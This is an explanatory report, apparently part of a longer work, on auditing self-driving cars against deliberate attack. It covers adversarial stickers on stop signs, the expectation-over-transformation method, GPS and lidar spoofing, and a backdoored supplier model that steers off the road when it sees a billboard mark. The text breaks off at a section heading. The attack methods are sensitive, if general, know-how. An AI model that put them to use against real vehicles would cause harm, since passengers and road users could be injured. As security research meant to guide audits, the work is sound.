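# Auditing Self-Driving Systems Against Deliberate Attack

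## How self-driving systems work and what an attacker can change

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle without a human driver. Several companies now run such vehicles as taxis in American cities. In November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026), Alphabet's Waymo was driving in San Diego, much of Los Angeles County and large parts of the San Francisco Bay Area. Zoox had carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas, and Tesla was operating its two-seat Cybercab in Austin. A security audit of such a system is a structured examination of how well it withstands deliberate attack, by testing it, reviewing how its developer built it, or both. Because the software acts on what the sensors record, an attacker can make it fail by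 changing what is in front of them, without breaking into the car's computer.

In the best-known example, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that a passer-by might take for vandalism (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They then tested pictures of the sign on a neural network they had trained to classify American road signs. The network labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in every picture taken from a fixed position, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video recorded while driving toward it at up to 20 miles per hour. It labelled every picture of the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand and did not test any driving software, so the experiment showed that a network can misread a physical object from many viewpoints, but not that a car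 would drive past the sign.

### From the sign to the brakes

Suppose a self-driving car approaches that sign. In the classic design, its software works in stages, and each stage passes its result to the next.

A self-driving system starts with its sensors. Cameras record color and brightness, lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. A satellite receiver and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, track the car's own motion. An attacker can change the scene, as the stickers do, or interfere with a sensor directly, for instance by spoofing, which means feeding it a false signal that it accepts as real. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defenses. Of the attacks, 63% altered the physical surroundings, 27.8%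 interfered with a sensor, and only 11.1% assumed malicious software or other access to the inside of the system.

Next, a detector searches each camera image for objects, marks where each one is and labels it. The attacker wants a wrong label, or no detection at all. The network in the sticker experiment was a classifier, which labels a picture that somebody has already cropped. Lu and colleagues tried the altered signs on common detectors and found that they did not fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). But Shen and colleagues count two papers from 2018 that demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues extended their own method to a detector.

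Tracking links detections from successive frames into one object with a position and a speed, so a single bad frame does little harm. An attacker therefore needs an error that persists. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to label about every tenth frame and take a majority vote. Voting protects against rare errors but makes frequent errors more certain. If 84.8% of frames are wrong and the frames fail independently, a vote over five of them goes wrong about 97% of the time. This figure is only a guide, because neighboring frames look alike and so are not independent. Tracking can also help an attacker. In a later survey of how sensor errors spread through autonomous vehicles, also titled *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that a tracker can turn a false detection that flickers on and off into a continuous object.

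Sensor fusion combines the sensors' readings into one estimate of the car's surroundings. To corrupt that estimate, a false reading from one sensor has to outweigh the readings from the others. This is difficult for an attacker with most objects, because a car that the camera misses still reflects laser pulses and radio waves. A stop sign is harder to protect because stickers barely change its shape or distance, so lidar provides little evidence against a false camera reading. The system depends on the camera for the colors and letters that give the sign its meaning.

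Map data can contradict the camera. Localization estimates where the car is, usually by matching sensor data and satellite positions to a detailed stored map, and that map may already contain the stop sign. Zhang and colleagues find that an altered sign leads to a traffic violation only in some situations, and only where the system has no map data to fall back on. An attacker can get around the map by spoofing the satellite signal, so that the car's estimated position shifts and the stored sign no longer lines up with the junction. The attacker can also choose a sign that the map does not contain, such as a temporary one at roadworks.

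Prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. An attacker can influence it with a real vehicle that moves in a misleading way, or with a false one. Zhang and colleagues examine a false car that exists only in the lidar data. Making it appear within five meters of a modern sensor is difficult, but a moving false car farther away is easier to sustain. The prediction stage can extend that car's motion into a collision course, which makes the real car brake hard even if the false one never comes close.

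Planning then chooses a path and a speed, such as stopping at the line, continuing or changing lanes. Wrong inputs may lead to a wrong plan, but an attacker can also exploit cautious planning by leaving a harmless object where it will make the car stop unnecessarily. Planning may also compensate for an earlier error. At the altered sign, the car can still brake for crossing traffic even if it has missed the sign. Control, the last stage, turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. An outsider mostly reaches it through the earlier stages or through the sensors that measure the car's motion. For example, researchers have disturbed inertial units with sound. Somebody with access to the car's software could change the commands themselves. Each command moves the car and changes what the sensors record next, which is one reason an error in one component need not make the vehicle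 behave wrongly.

Research has covered these stages unevenly. More than 86% of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed concerned perception (detection, tracking and related tasks), and none of it attacked prediction or planning. The 121 papers that Zhang and colleagues selected, published up to 2025, include attacks on both, but only a few.

### Who is driving, and with what software

The harm from a wrong plan depends partly on whether a person is there to correct it. The engineering association SAE sorts vehicles into six levels on this basis. At Level 0 the car can only warn the driver. At Level 1 it controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. At Level 3 the car drives itself within its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed for). The driver may look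 away there but has to take over on request. Level 4 needs no driver inside that domain, and Level 5 would need none anywhere.

A car's automation level describes how the driver and the system divide the work of driving. It affects what an audit result means, but it doesn't measure how well the system resists attack. If drivers corrected every sign the system misread, that would be good news for a Level 2 car but irrelevant to a driverless taxi. The same company can run services with and without drivers. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* reports that all of Tesla's robotaxis in California have safety drivers, while the company has begun driverless service elsewhere. The conditions in which a system may drive can also change, so an auditor has to record which ones a test covered. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned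 Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused its freeway driving everywhere.

The software has changed more than the levels have. In a modular system, engineers give each stage a defined task and can inspect what passes between stages. In an end-to-end model, a single training process shapes every step from sensor data to driving decisions. Some newer designs add a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and can answer or give instructions in words. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry relied overwhelmingly on modular designs and used end-to-end models only for demonstrations, but that description is now out of date.

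Tesla has moved furthest from a design divided into separate modules. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes one network in which "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," as quoted by Teslarati. Gradients are the correction signals a network learns from. The British developer Wayve also trains a single large model for the whole driving task. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points to a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram, and doubts that Tesla's or Wayve's software is as undivided as the company's marketing suggests.

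Waymo combines the modular and end-to-end approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large components. A sensor fusion encoder turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical descriptions, quickly enough for emergency reactions. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that such models are too slow for real-time control, so this one contributes only hints. A "world decoder" takes the output of both components, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Engineers train all three together, so the system is end-to-end as well as modular. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says in the Understanding AI article that "end-to-end" describes a way of training,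 which a system with separate modules can use.

Waymo also runs a separate onboard check that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. Whether this check catches errors caused by an altered sign depends on where it gets its information about the road. In Waymo's 2025 description, the decoder itself produces signals for validating the path. If the check relied on the same decoder for the speed limit or the location of a stop line, it would approve a path based on the decoder's mistake. An audit could usefully establish early on how independent the check is from the decoder.

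NVIDIA, which supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a classical safety system. Electrek reports that the car launched as "Level 2+", which in practice means Level 2, and that NVIDIA's chief executive promised it would also get the company's Alpamayo reasoning models. These models take in images and language and output driving actions, and NVIDIA also offers them to other developers of robotaxis and Level 4 vehicles (NVIDIA, 2026). Zoox built its taxi from the ground up, without a steering wheel or pedals. The Los Angeles Times describes the vehicle but not its driving software, so an auditor would have to ask Zoox which of these designs it uses.

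The design of a self-driving system affects where an attacker can interfere with it. A modular system offers several narrow targets, but if an attack makes the car miss a stop sign, an auditor can find the stage where the sign was lost. A single network may never represent the sign separately, so the auditor may have to infer the cause from the car's behavior. If the system uses a vision-language model, an attacker may also be able to influence it with written words in the scene.

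### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is something that an attacker places in or sends to the system's surroundings or sensors, chosen to make it err. Dirt on a sign may cause the same error, but nobody selected the dirt for its effect. The selection can be written as a search for the change *d* that solves

$$\max_{d \in D}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,L\big(f(t(x+d)),\,y\big)\,\big]$$

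Here *x* is the original object, such as the surface of the stop sign, and *d* is what the attacker adds to it. *D* is the set of changes the attacker can make. For stickers, *D* excludes colors that a printer cannot reproduce and anything beyond the edge of the sign, such as the trees behind it, which the attacker does not control. Each *t* is one viewing condition, a particular distance, angle and light, and *t*(*x* + *d*) is the image that reaches the model under that condition. *T* is the range of conditions, with a probability for each. The model is *f*, and *y* is the correct answer, "stop". The loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. E is the average of the loss over the conditions in *T*, and the attacker looks for the *d* in *D* that makes this average as large as possible.

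Averaging the loss over different views makes the attack work outdoors. A camera on a moving car never records the same image of a sign twice, and a change tuned to one photograph often stops working after a slight turn or a change of light. Suppose one set of stickers produces a loss of 10 from directly in front and 0 from three other positions, while another produces a loss of 4 from all four. Tuning to the frontal photograph favors the first set, but its average loss is only 2.5, so averaging favors the second set, which would interfere with a passing car's vision system.

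*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging under the name "expectation over transformation". Its best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle with an altered surface pattern. In 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, an image classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times, and a turtle twice. The attack was less reliable on a printed baseball altered to be classified as an espresso, which received the chosen label in 59 photographs and the correct one in 10. The wider the range of conditions an attack must work in, the larger the change to the object generally has to be, so an attack designed to work at every distance and angle is easier for people to notice.

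The formula rewards any wrong answer. Both papers attempted the harder task of producing one particular wrong answer, so they adjusted the calculation to favor a chosen label. An audit that counts only the chosen label would understate the danger, because a car fails to stop at a stop sign whether the model outputs "Speed Limit 45" or "Yield". When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their pictures less carefully, their main classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 70% of cases on average and some wrong label in 90%. For a second classifier, the figures were 60% and 100%.

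The average can mislead in two ways. *T* is the attacker's or tester's model of the world, and it can leave things out. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs alongside simulated changes because they expected simulation to miss physical effects. A high average may also come from conditions that do not matter. If the car's vision model misreads the sign from far away but reads it correctly with enough road left to brake, the attack can have a fairly high average even though the car stops.

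### What the attacker knows and wants

To solve the formula directly, the attacker must know how *f* works internally. In a white-box test, the tester knows the model's structure and learned parameters, so he can calculate which changes raise the loss fastest. In a black-box test, the tester sees at most the model's inputs and outputs. The practical method is then often a transfer attack, in which the attacker develops the change on a model he has and tries it on one he cannot inspect. This can work because separately trained models often share weaknesses, but it is not guaranteed to.

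Most early research assumed white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's parameters. Shen and colleagues classed 66.7% of attacks as white-box, 9.3% as black-box and the remaining 24.1% as gray-box, where the attacker lacks the parameters but may still need the model's confidence scores or details of the sensors. Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box assumption on the grounds that an attacker without the model file could approximate the model by reverse engineering, and that defenders should prepare for the strongest opponent in any case. For an audit, a white-box test is the better way to find out whether a weakness exists, and the developer can grant the necessary access. Transfer tests, which try an attack developed on the tester's own model against the target system, are more informative about how easily an outsider could exploit the weakness. However, a failed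 transfer attack may only mean that the tester's model was a poor stand-in.

Attacks also differ in the error they aim to cause. A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not. The altered stop sign does both, because the system misses the stop sign and detects a speed limit sign instead. Hiding a vehicle or pedestrian tends to cause a collision, while making one appear tends to cause sudden braking or leave the car blocking the road. Hiding is also harder to sustain. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, an attack that removes an object has to succeed in practically every frame, because a few correct detections are enough to restore the object. A false object can cause braking even if it appears only part of the time.

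### Safety, security and four kinds of audit

Security differs from safety in that it deals with failures someone causes on purpose, rather than accidents such as sun glare blinding a camera or a branch hiding a sign. The same defect can lead to both, since a network that misreads a sign with stickers on it may well misread one with ordinary graffiti. But the likelihood of each has to be judged differently. A safety engineer can ask how often a dangerous situation occurs per million miles, whereas an attacker can search for that situation and recreate it at other junctions.

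Redundant sensors can give a developer an excellent argument that a vehicle is safe against accidental failures, but no argument that it is secure against attack. If a camera and a lidar each miss an object once in a thousand times, and do so independently, both miss it once in a million. That calculation holds for accidents with separate causes, but not when an attacker builds one object that both sensors miss, which several of the papers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues attempt.

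People use the word "audit" for at least four activities, and each produces a different result for the stop sign. In a penetration test, specialists try to break a defined target in a limited time. The target might be the component that reads signs, and the result would be a list of the weaknesses they exploited. An empty list means that these testers found nothing in the time they had.

In a red-team exercise, testers start from a harmful outcome, such as a car crossing a junction without stopping, and choose how to cause it. They might alter a stop sign, shift the car's estimated position or try to deceive a remote operator. Managers often don't tell the staff who monitor the fleet about the exercise, to learn whether anybody notices.

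A review of the developer's processes may not involve any attack. Reviewers read records and interview engineers to find out whether altered signs appear in the list of threats, who decided that the map was enough protection, and which tests the team repeated after the last software update. They can uncover an omission that affects every car in the fleet, but they cannot measure how often a car misses an altered sign.

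An official approval is an authority's decision that a manufacturer or vehicle model meets legal requirements, such as those in UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. The authority may accept penetration tests and process reviews as evidence. The approval covers only those requirements, so if they don't include a test with altered road signs, an approved car may never have been tested that way.

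## What crash records and test miles can and cannot show about attackers

Most public evidence about the safety of self-driving cars comes from ordinary driving rather than security audits. Operators count miles and crashes, regulators collect crash reports and investigate defects, and engineers replay past crashes in simulation. These methods are good at finding failures that recur in traffic, but much weaker at finding failures that happen only when someone deliberately causes them.

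### The mileage record

In September 2026 Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million miles its taxis had driven without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company calculated that they had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82% regardless of who was at fault. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or worse. For injury crashes, it was 93% for those involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

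These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. If crashes happen independently, the 95% margin of error on 185 is about plus or minus 27, so chance alone would vary the reduction only from about 79% to 85%. The human figure is less certain, because it is based on crash rates on surface streets and people do not report every minor collision. Waymo (2023) acknowledged that such data need calibration, and that a fair comparison between self-driving systems has to allow for road type, traffic, weather and time of day. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million Waymo miles that also favored Waymo, with 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

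There is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. This evidence does not show how safe the taxis are against deliberate attacks. The September analysis does not mention attackers, and a taxi that would misread an altered stop sign still adds safe miles to the record if it never meets one.

### Crash reports, replays and investigations

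American companies must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force from June 16, 2025 until April 2028, covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Less serious crashes involving those systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle struck something, or it was the only vehicle involved.

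These rules don't cover some likely results of an attack. A reportable crash requires a physical impact, so if a taxi misreads a stop sign and crosses an empty junction, its operator has nothing to report. If a false object makes the taxi brake and another car hits it from behind, the operator has to report the collision only if it meets the five-day criteria or causes more than $1,000 of damage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies, and it saw no need for independent verification of the reports.

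The text of the order has no category for deliberate interference. The 2022 crash file, which Newsio (2022) reposted, does have separate columns for snow, fog or smoke, rain and severe wind, as well as for lighting and the road surface. A company that suspected an attack could say so in the free-text account of the crash, but it may also claim that the account contains confidential business information, and the public version would then leave out that passage. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) notes that the 2025 amendment reduced the number of fields, so an auditor should check the current web form rather than older descriptions of it.

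NHTSA calls its crash-reporting order an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and says it is not meant for comparing companies. The agency's guide to the published data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, that one crash may appear several times, and that the totals are not adjusted for exposure, such as the miles each fleet drives. These limits make crash rates hard to compare. Attacks are also hard to identify in the data, because a successful one would look like an ordinary driving error unless somebody had examined the scene before the attacker removed the evidence.

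To replay a past crash, engineers rebuild it in simulation, put their driving software in the place of one of the drivers, and see whether the collision still happens. In 2023 Waymo listed reconstructions of fatal crashes and collision-avoidance tests as part of its safety evidence. But recorded crashes mostly result from human mistakes, and a pattern designed to fool a neural network would rarely have fooled a human driver, so such attacks don't appear in the records. If the simulator gives the software a ready-made list of nearby objects instead of camera images, the test also skips the detector that most published attacks target. Replay becomes more useful after researchers have found an attack, because engineers can then add it to the tests they run on every new software version.

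Investigations usually begin with an incident on the road. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a copy of a 2026 Verge article, describes a Waymo taxi that struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica. The car was travelling at about 17 miles per hour before it braked, and Waymo said it had slowed to about 6 just before the impact. The child reported minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. An investigation like this can establish in detail why one car failed in one place. If it finds a defect, the manufacturer can recall the whole fleet, often with a software update.

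Regulators can sometimes act without a crash, however. Bode reported at Techdirt in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab complied with federal safety standards. The general order also allows for defect investigations based on incidents without a collision, and the law requires a defect to be fixed if it creates an unreasonable risk, even without a crash. A convincing demonstration of an attack could therefore lead to a recall, but crash reporting does not require anyone to produce one.

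### How many miles show that a car is safe

Suppose a fleet drives *N* miles without a fatality. If fatalities occur independently at a true rate of λ per mile, the probability of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda N}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

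The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. American drivers at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*N* equal to that rate gives 275 million miles without a death, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the upper bound would rise to about 4.74/*N*, and the fleet would need 435 million miles to support the same claim.

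Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes much longer. It requires a count of about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count *n* is roughly 1.96/√*n*. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale.

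Larger fleets have since weakened the practical part of this argument. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor asked why anyone should assume only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo's total rose from 220.6 million miles in March 2026 to more than 270 million in June, and at that pace the company would drive another 275 million in about 17 months. We can already learn a good deal about injuries from its record, but the record is still short for judging deaths. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would only just bring the upper bound on its death rate down to the human rate in the RAND study.

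Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected to expecting test miles alone to prove that a car is safe. Nobody puts a car on the road without earlier evidence of its safety, so he and his colleagues calculate how much the driving adds to that evidence. This approach seems more realistic, and it lets a developer test directly how the car responds to an attack, then use the miles to check its behavior in ordinary traffic.

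### Why the bound fails against an attacker

The overall crash rate is a sum over all the situations a car can meet. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance per mile of meeting situation *x*, and *h*(*x*) the chance that the car then crashes. In the simplest case

$$\lambda=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)\le\frac{3}{N}\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x)\le\frac{3}{N\,p(x)}$$

This limit is useful for common situations. If a car meets a double-parked van every ten miles and has no crashes in 270 million miles, its chance of crashing at any one van must be tiny. But once *p*(*x*) falls below 3/*N*, the limit on *h*(*x*) is greater than one, which rules nothing out because a probability can never exceed one. For any situation that occurs less than once in 90 million miles, a crash-free record of 270 million miles is compatible with a car that crashes every time the situation occurs.

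Suppose a trigger, such as an unusual pattern on a sign, arises by chance once in 10 billion miles. The probability of meeting it at least once in 100 million miles is $1-e^{-0.01}$, or about 1%. In 270 million miles it is 2.7%. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the fleet would have to drive 30 billion miles, which would take about 150 years at Waymo's recent pace. A safety engineer could reasonably leave such a trigger until later, because even if it always caused a crash, it would add almost nothing to the crash rate.

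An attacker can put the trigger on a busy street, where every passing car meets it, instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. If a hundred taxis pass in a day and the trigger causes an error in one out of ten, ten taxis make the error that day. The attacker has changed only *p*(*x*), and the software's vulnerability, *h*(*x*), is the same as before. Mileage limits the product of the two, so it provides no protection when an attacker controls *p*(*x*).

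Driving experience can still rule out some crude weaknesses. Cars pass dirty, bent and painted signs much more often than once in 10 billion miles, and a system that misread most of them would soon have noticeable problems. The driving record is therefore more likely to include an accidental version of an attack that works with many kinds of marks than of one that needs a precise pattern. But a calculated pattern may arise by chance even less often than once in 10 billion miles.

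Counting past attacks does not show how likely future ones are, because the rate can change. Attackers can read a newly published method, copy one another or wait until the cars reach a city that interests them. If nobody attacked an operator's cars in 270 million miles, the operator could reasonably say that attacks were very rare over those miles, but it would have to assume a stable rate to conclude that they will stay rare.

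### Has deliberate attack had less attention?

Researchers have studied these attacks intensively. Shen and colleagues surveyed papers from 2017 to 2021, 85% of which appeared after 2019. Forty-eight of the surveyed papers presented new attacks, but only eight presented effective new defenses. Many countries also have cybersecurity rules for vehicles.

Public statistics and plans emphasize crashes and road behavior more than deliberate attacks. Waymo's headline figures cover crashes and injuries, and NHTSA's order covers crashes. Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) reports that under the US Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy, NHTSA will continue defect investigations, recalls and crash reporting. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for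 how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps. In July the department urged developers to keep their cars out of the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists end-of-year work on tires, lights for automated vehicles, recalls and aftermarket modifications, along with a research workshop on automated driving. It lists no work on deliberate attack. NHTSA has also withdrawn its proposal for a voluntary program to evaluate automated vehicles (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It is unclear whether that program would have covered attacks, but it would have let federal officials examine a system outside a crash investigation.

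None of this shows that companies neglect deliberate attack internally. A developer may run attack tests every week and keep the results secret to avoid helping attackers. Deliberate attack has had less attention in public safety statistics and in much of the recent American federal agenda, but not in academic research. Outsiders cannot tell whether it gets less attention in companies' private testing.

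### Why crashes receive more attention

Reporting duties explain much of the difference. NHTSA named 106 companies in its order and expects them to report about 5,425 crashes a year involving systems at Level 3 and above, and another 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. Companies therefore need staff and software to detect and describe crashes, and they can use the same work in their public safety claims. Waymo updates its online crash statistics to match the federal reporting schedule. The order does not require companies to keep a comparable count of the attacks their cars withstood.

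The lack of confirmed attacks is harder to interpret. The published demonstrations are experiments by researchers, and the federal data cannot show whether anyone has used such an attack to cause a crash on a public road. Suppose investigators recognize a share *r* of successful attacks. If they have confirmed none, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of successful attacks is about 3/*r*, which is three if they recognize every attack and sixty if they recognize one in twenty. Nobody has measured *r*, and the absence of a category for interference in the reporting order can only lower it. Such attacks are still most likely rare, since many successful ones would probably have left some physical evidence or a boastful video, but the crash data add little support for this conclusion.

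Researchers usually cannot inspect a commercial robotaxi's software, so they test open-source systems or models they trained themselves, and a company can reply that its own system is different. Shen and colleagues found that few papers by security researchers came with open code, which makes it harder for a company to repeat an attack on its own cars. They also found few vehicle-level tests, so regulators have had limited evidence of how a detector error would affect a car in traffic.

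Cost also favors crash records and test miles over attack tests. An operator collects miles while earning fares, and NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours of staff time. An attack test needs specialists, a safe place to work and many repetitions, and it may have to be redone after an important software update. Shen and colleagues proposed that researchers share a common platform because whole-vehicle tests take so much engineering work. These costs explain why a small company might do little attack testing, but they are a less convincing reason for a company that already operates thousands of cars and has its own simulators and test tracks.

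Liability may also discourage testing. Manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA whether or not a crash has occurred. A company that finds a serious weakness has a written record of it and must decide whether it is a defect, though the company could still argue that the attacker alone would be to blame for any harm. This explanation is inferred from incentives, and some incentives favor testing. After an attack, a company that had never looked for the weakness would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care.

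### The dispute over priority

The strongest argument for the present priority is that crashes are already happening. NHTSA expects 5,425 crashes each year from systems at Level 3 and above, about 2,810 of them serious enough to require a five-day report. An engineer can expect to prevent injuries this year by making the cars better at noticing pedestrians, but may prevent none by making them resist a sticker designed to fool them. If Waymo's comparison with human drivers is roughly right, delaying a safer service while specialists search for exotic weaknesses would also do harm.

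Someone who only wants to do damage also has simpler methods. They can throw a stone from a bridge or remove a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. They can also exploit how the car drives. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment to NHTSA in which Maxim Vovenko warned that drivers might cut in front of automated vehicles or brake-check them because they expect the vehicle to avoid a collision. An attacker of this kind has little reason to acquire a neural network or a printer, since none of these methods requires either.

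This argument is persuasive about casual vandals but less so about attackers with larger aims. Someone who throws a stone damages one car and has to throw another to damage the next. Cars in a robotaxi fleet usually share their driving software, so an attack that works on one will probably work on others running the same version. Human drivers vary more, so a confusing sign will mislead some of them while others notice what the traffic around them is doing. Shared software also makes an attack more worth developing, because the same work could be used against thousands of cars.

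Deniability gives an attacker another reason to choose an altered object. A stone on the back seat is plain evidence of a crime, but a few stickers look like ordinary vandalism, and if the attacker removes them, the incident looks like a failure of the car. That could suit someone who wants to discredit a company, or a group that wants to cause disruption without being identified. The operator might spend weeks looking for an accidental fault while the same method kept working elsewhere.

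The argument from scale has limits. A shared flaw does not make all the cars fail at once, since an attacker who relies on altered signs still has to put one on every street he wants to affect. Attacks over a network could reach many cars much faster, but they target the software and communications around the car. The larger danger with altered objects is that once somebody publishes a working pattern, people without expertise can copy it. The operator can, however, fix a shared flaw across the fleet with one update if it has recognized the attack.

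The evidence so far gives companies good reason to devote most of their effort to ordinary crashes, but not to let crash statistics decide how much they spend on attacks. A fragile system that nobody has tried to fool can have the same low crash rate as a robust one, and a modest number of direct tests can begin to tell them apart. NHTSA is planning to turn its general order into a permanent regulation, and could improve the data at little expense by adding a field for suspected deliberate interference. Companies would miss some attacks, but investigators could search the reports for patterns.

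## Setting the scope: attackers, goals and routes to harm

Auditors don't have time to test every possible attack on a self-driving car, so they begin with a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and means. The threat model determines which tests belong in the audit and how far anyone can rely on a good result. For example, a self-driving taxi that withstands attacks by strangers using stickers may still fail if a supplier has tampered with its training data.

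### Choosing an attacker

The attacker's goal defines what counts as a successful attack. If the goal is a collision, testers have to include attacks that hide real objects as well as attacks that cause sudden braking. If the goal is a traffic violation, a taxi that crosses an empty junction without stopping has failed the test even if nobody is hurt. An attacker who only wants to strand the car may need just a harmless object in the right place. If the goal is to steal private data, the audit has to examine cabin cameras, trip records and company servers, and driving tests contribute little.

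Gupta and Passerone (2026) list eight kinds of attack on a car's vision system in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. One is evasion, which means manipulating the system's inputs, for example by altering signs. Others are data exfiltration, the theft of data, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular recording was part of the training data. An audit that covers only collisions would leave out both of these privacy attacks.

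An attacker may have an exact copy of a car's detector without knowing how the car combines the detector's output with lidar and the map. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates knowledge of the model and knowledge of the car separately. An audit is strictest when it assumes the attacker has full knowledge of both, which also covers insiders. If it assumes no inside knowledge, it tests only what an outsider could do, and its result becomes less useful if the model leaks.

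Some assumptions credit the attacker with too much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that tunes false satellite signals to the victim's lidar data, which a stranger would be unlikely to have.

The attacker's access determines which attacks the auditor can set aside. Someone at the roadside can alter signs or leave objects, but has only a few seconds with each passing car. A driver in another vehicle can stay in front of the taxi for minutes, which helps with attacks that need a long run of errors. In one simulated attack that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues review, researchers disguised a pattern as an advertisement on the back of a truck. The car behind either failed to detect the truck or overestimated its distance. A passenger can reach screens, sockets and door handles with no driver there to notice, and a network attacker doesn't have to be near the car.

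A supplier can attack a car long before it reaches the road by planting errors in components, maps or training data. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Dede, Naydenov and colleagues warned that the automotive supply chain now included models that outside companies had already trained. An audit that leaves out suppliers may miss a model that behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. In one experiment in the 2026 taxonomy, such a model steered off the road in a simulator when it encountered a particular mark on a billboard.

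The attacker's budget covers money, time and skill. A limit of one weekend and hand tools rules out custom electronics, while six months and a specialist team would allow most of the published attacks. If auditors spend ten days on an attack but assume the attacker has six months, their failure is weak evidence that the attacker would also fail.

The auditor also has to decide whether the attacker is targeting one car or a fleet. To harm a particular passenger, an attacker must know where that passenger's taxi will be, so the audit should examine how easily outsiders can follow a trip. An attacker who wants to disrupt a fleet can accept a low success rate on each car. For that attacker, the audit should focus more on update servers, shared models and patterns that other people could copy, and much less on attacks that need a technician beside every car.

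A finished threat model might describe an outsider who has a similar detector but no access to the car, can place objects on public land, has three months, and wants any taxi in the fleet to cross a junction without stopping. Four goals, three levels of knowledge (white-, gray- and black-box), five kinds of access and two scales give 120 combinations, not counting differences in budget. Many make little sense, but auditors still need a way to choose among the rest.

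### Ranking the threats

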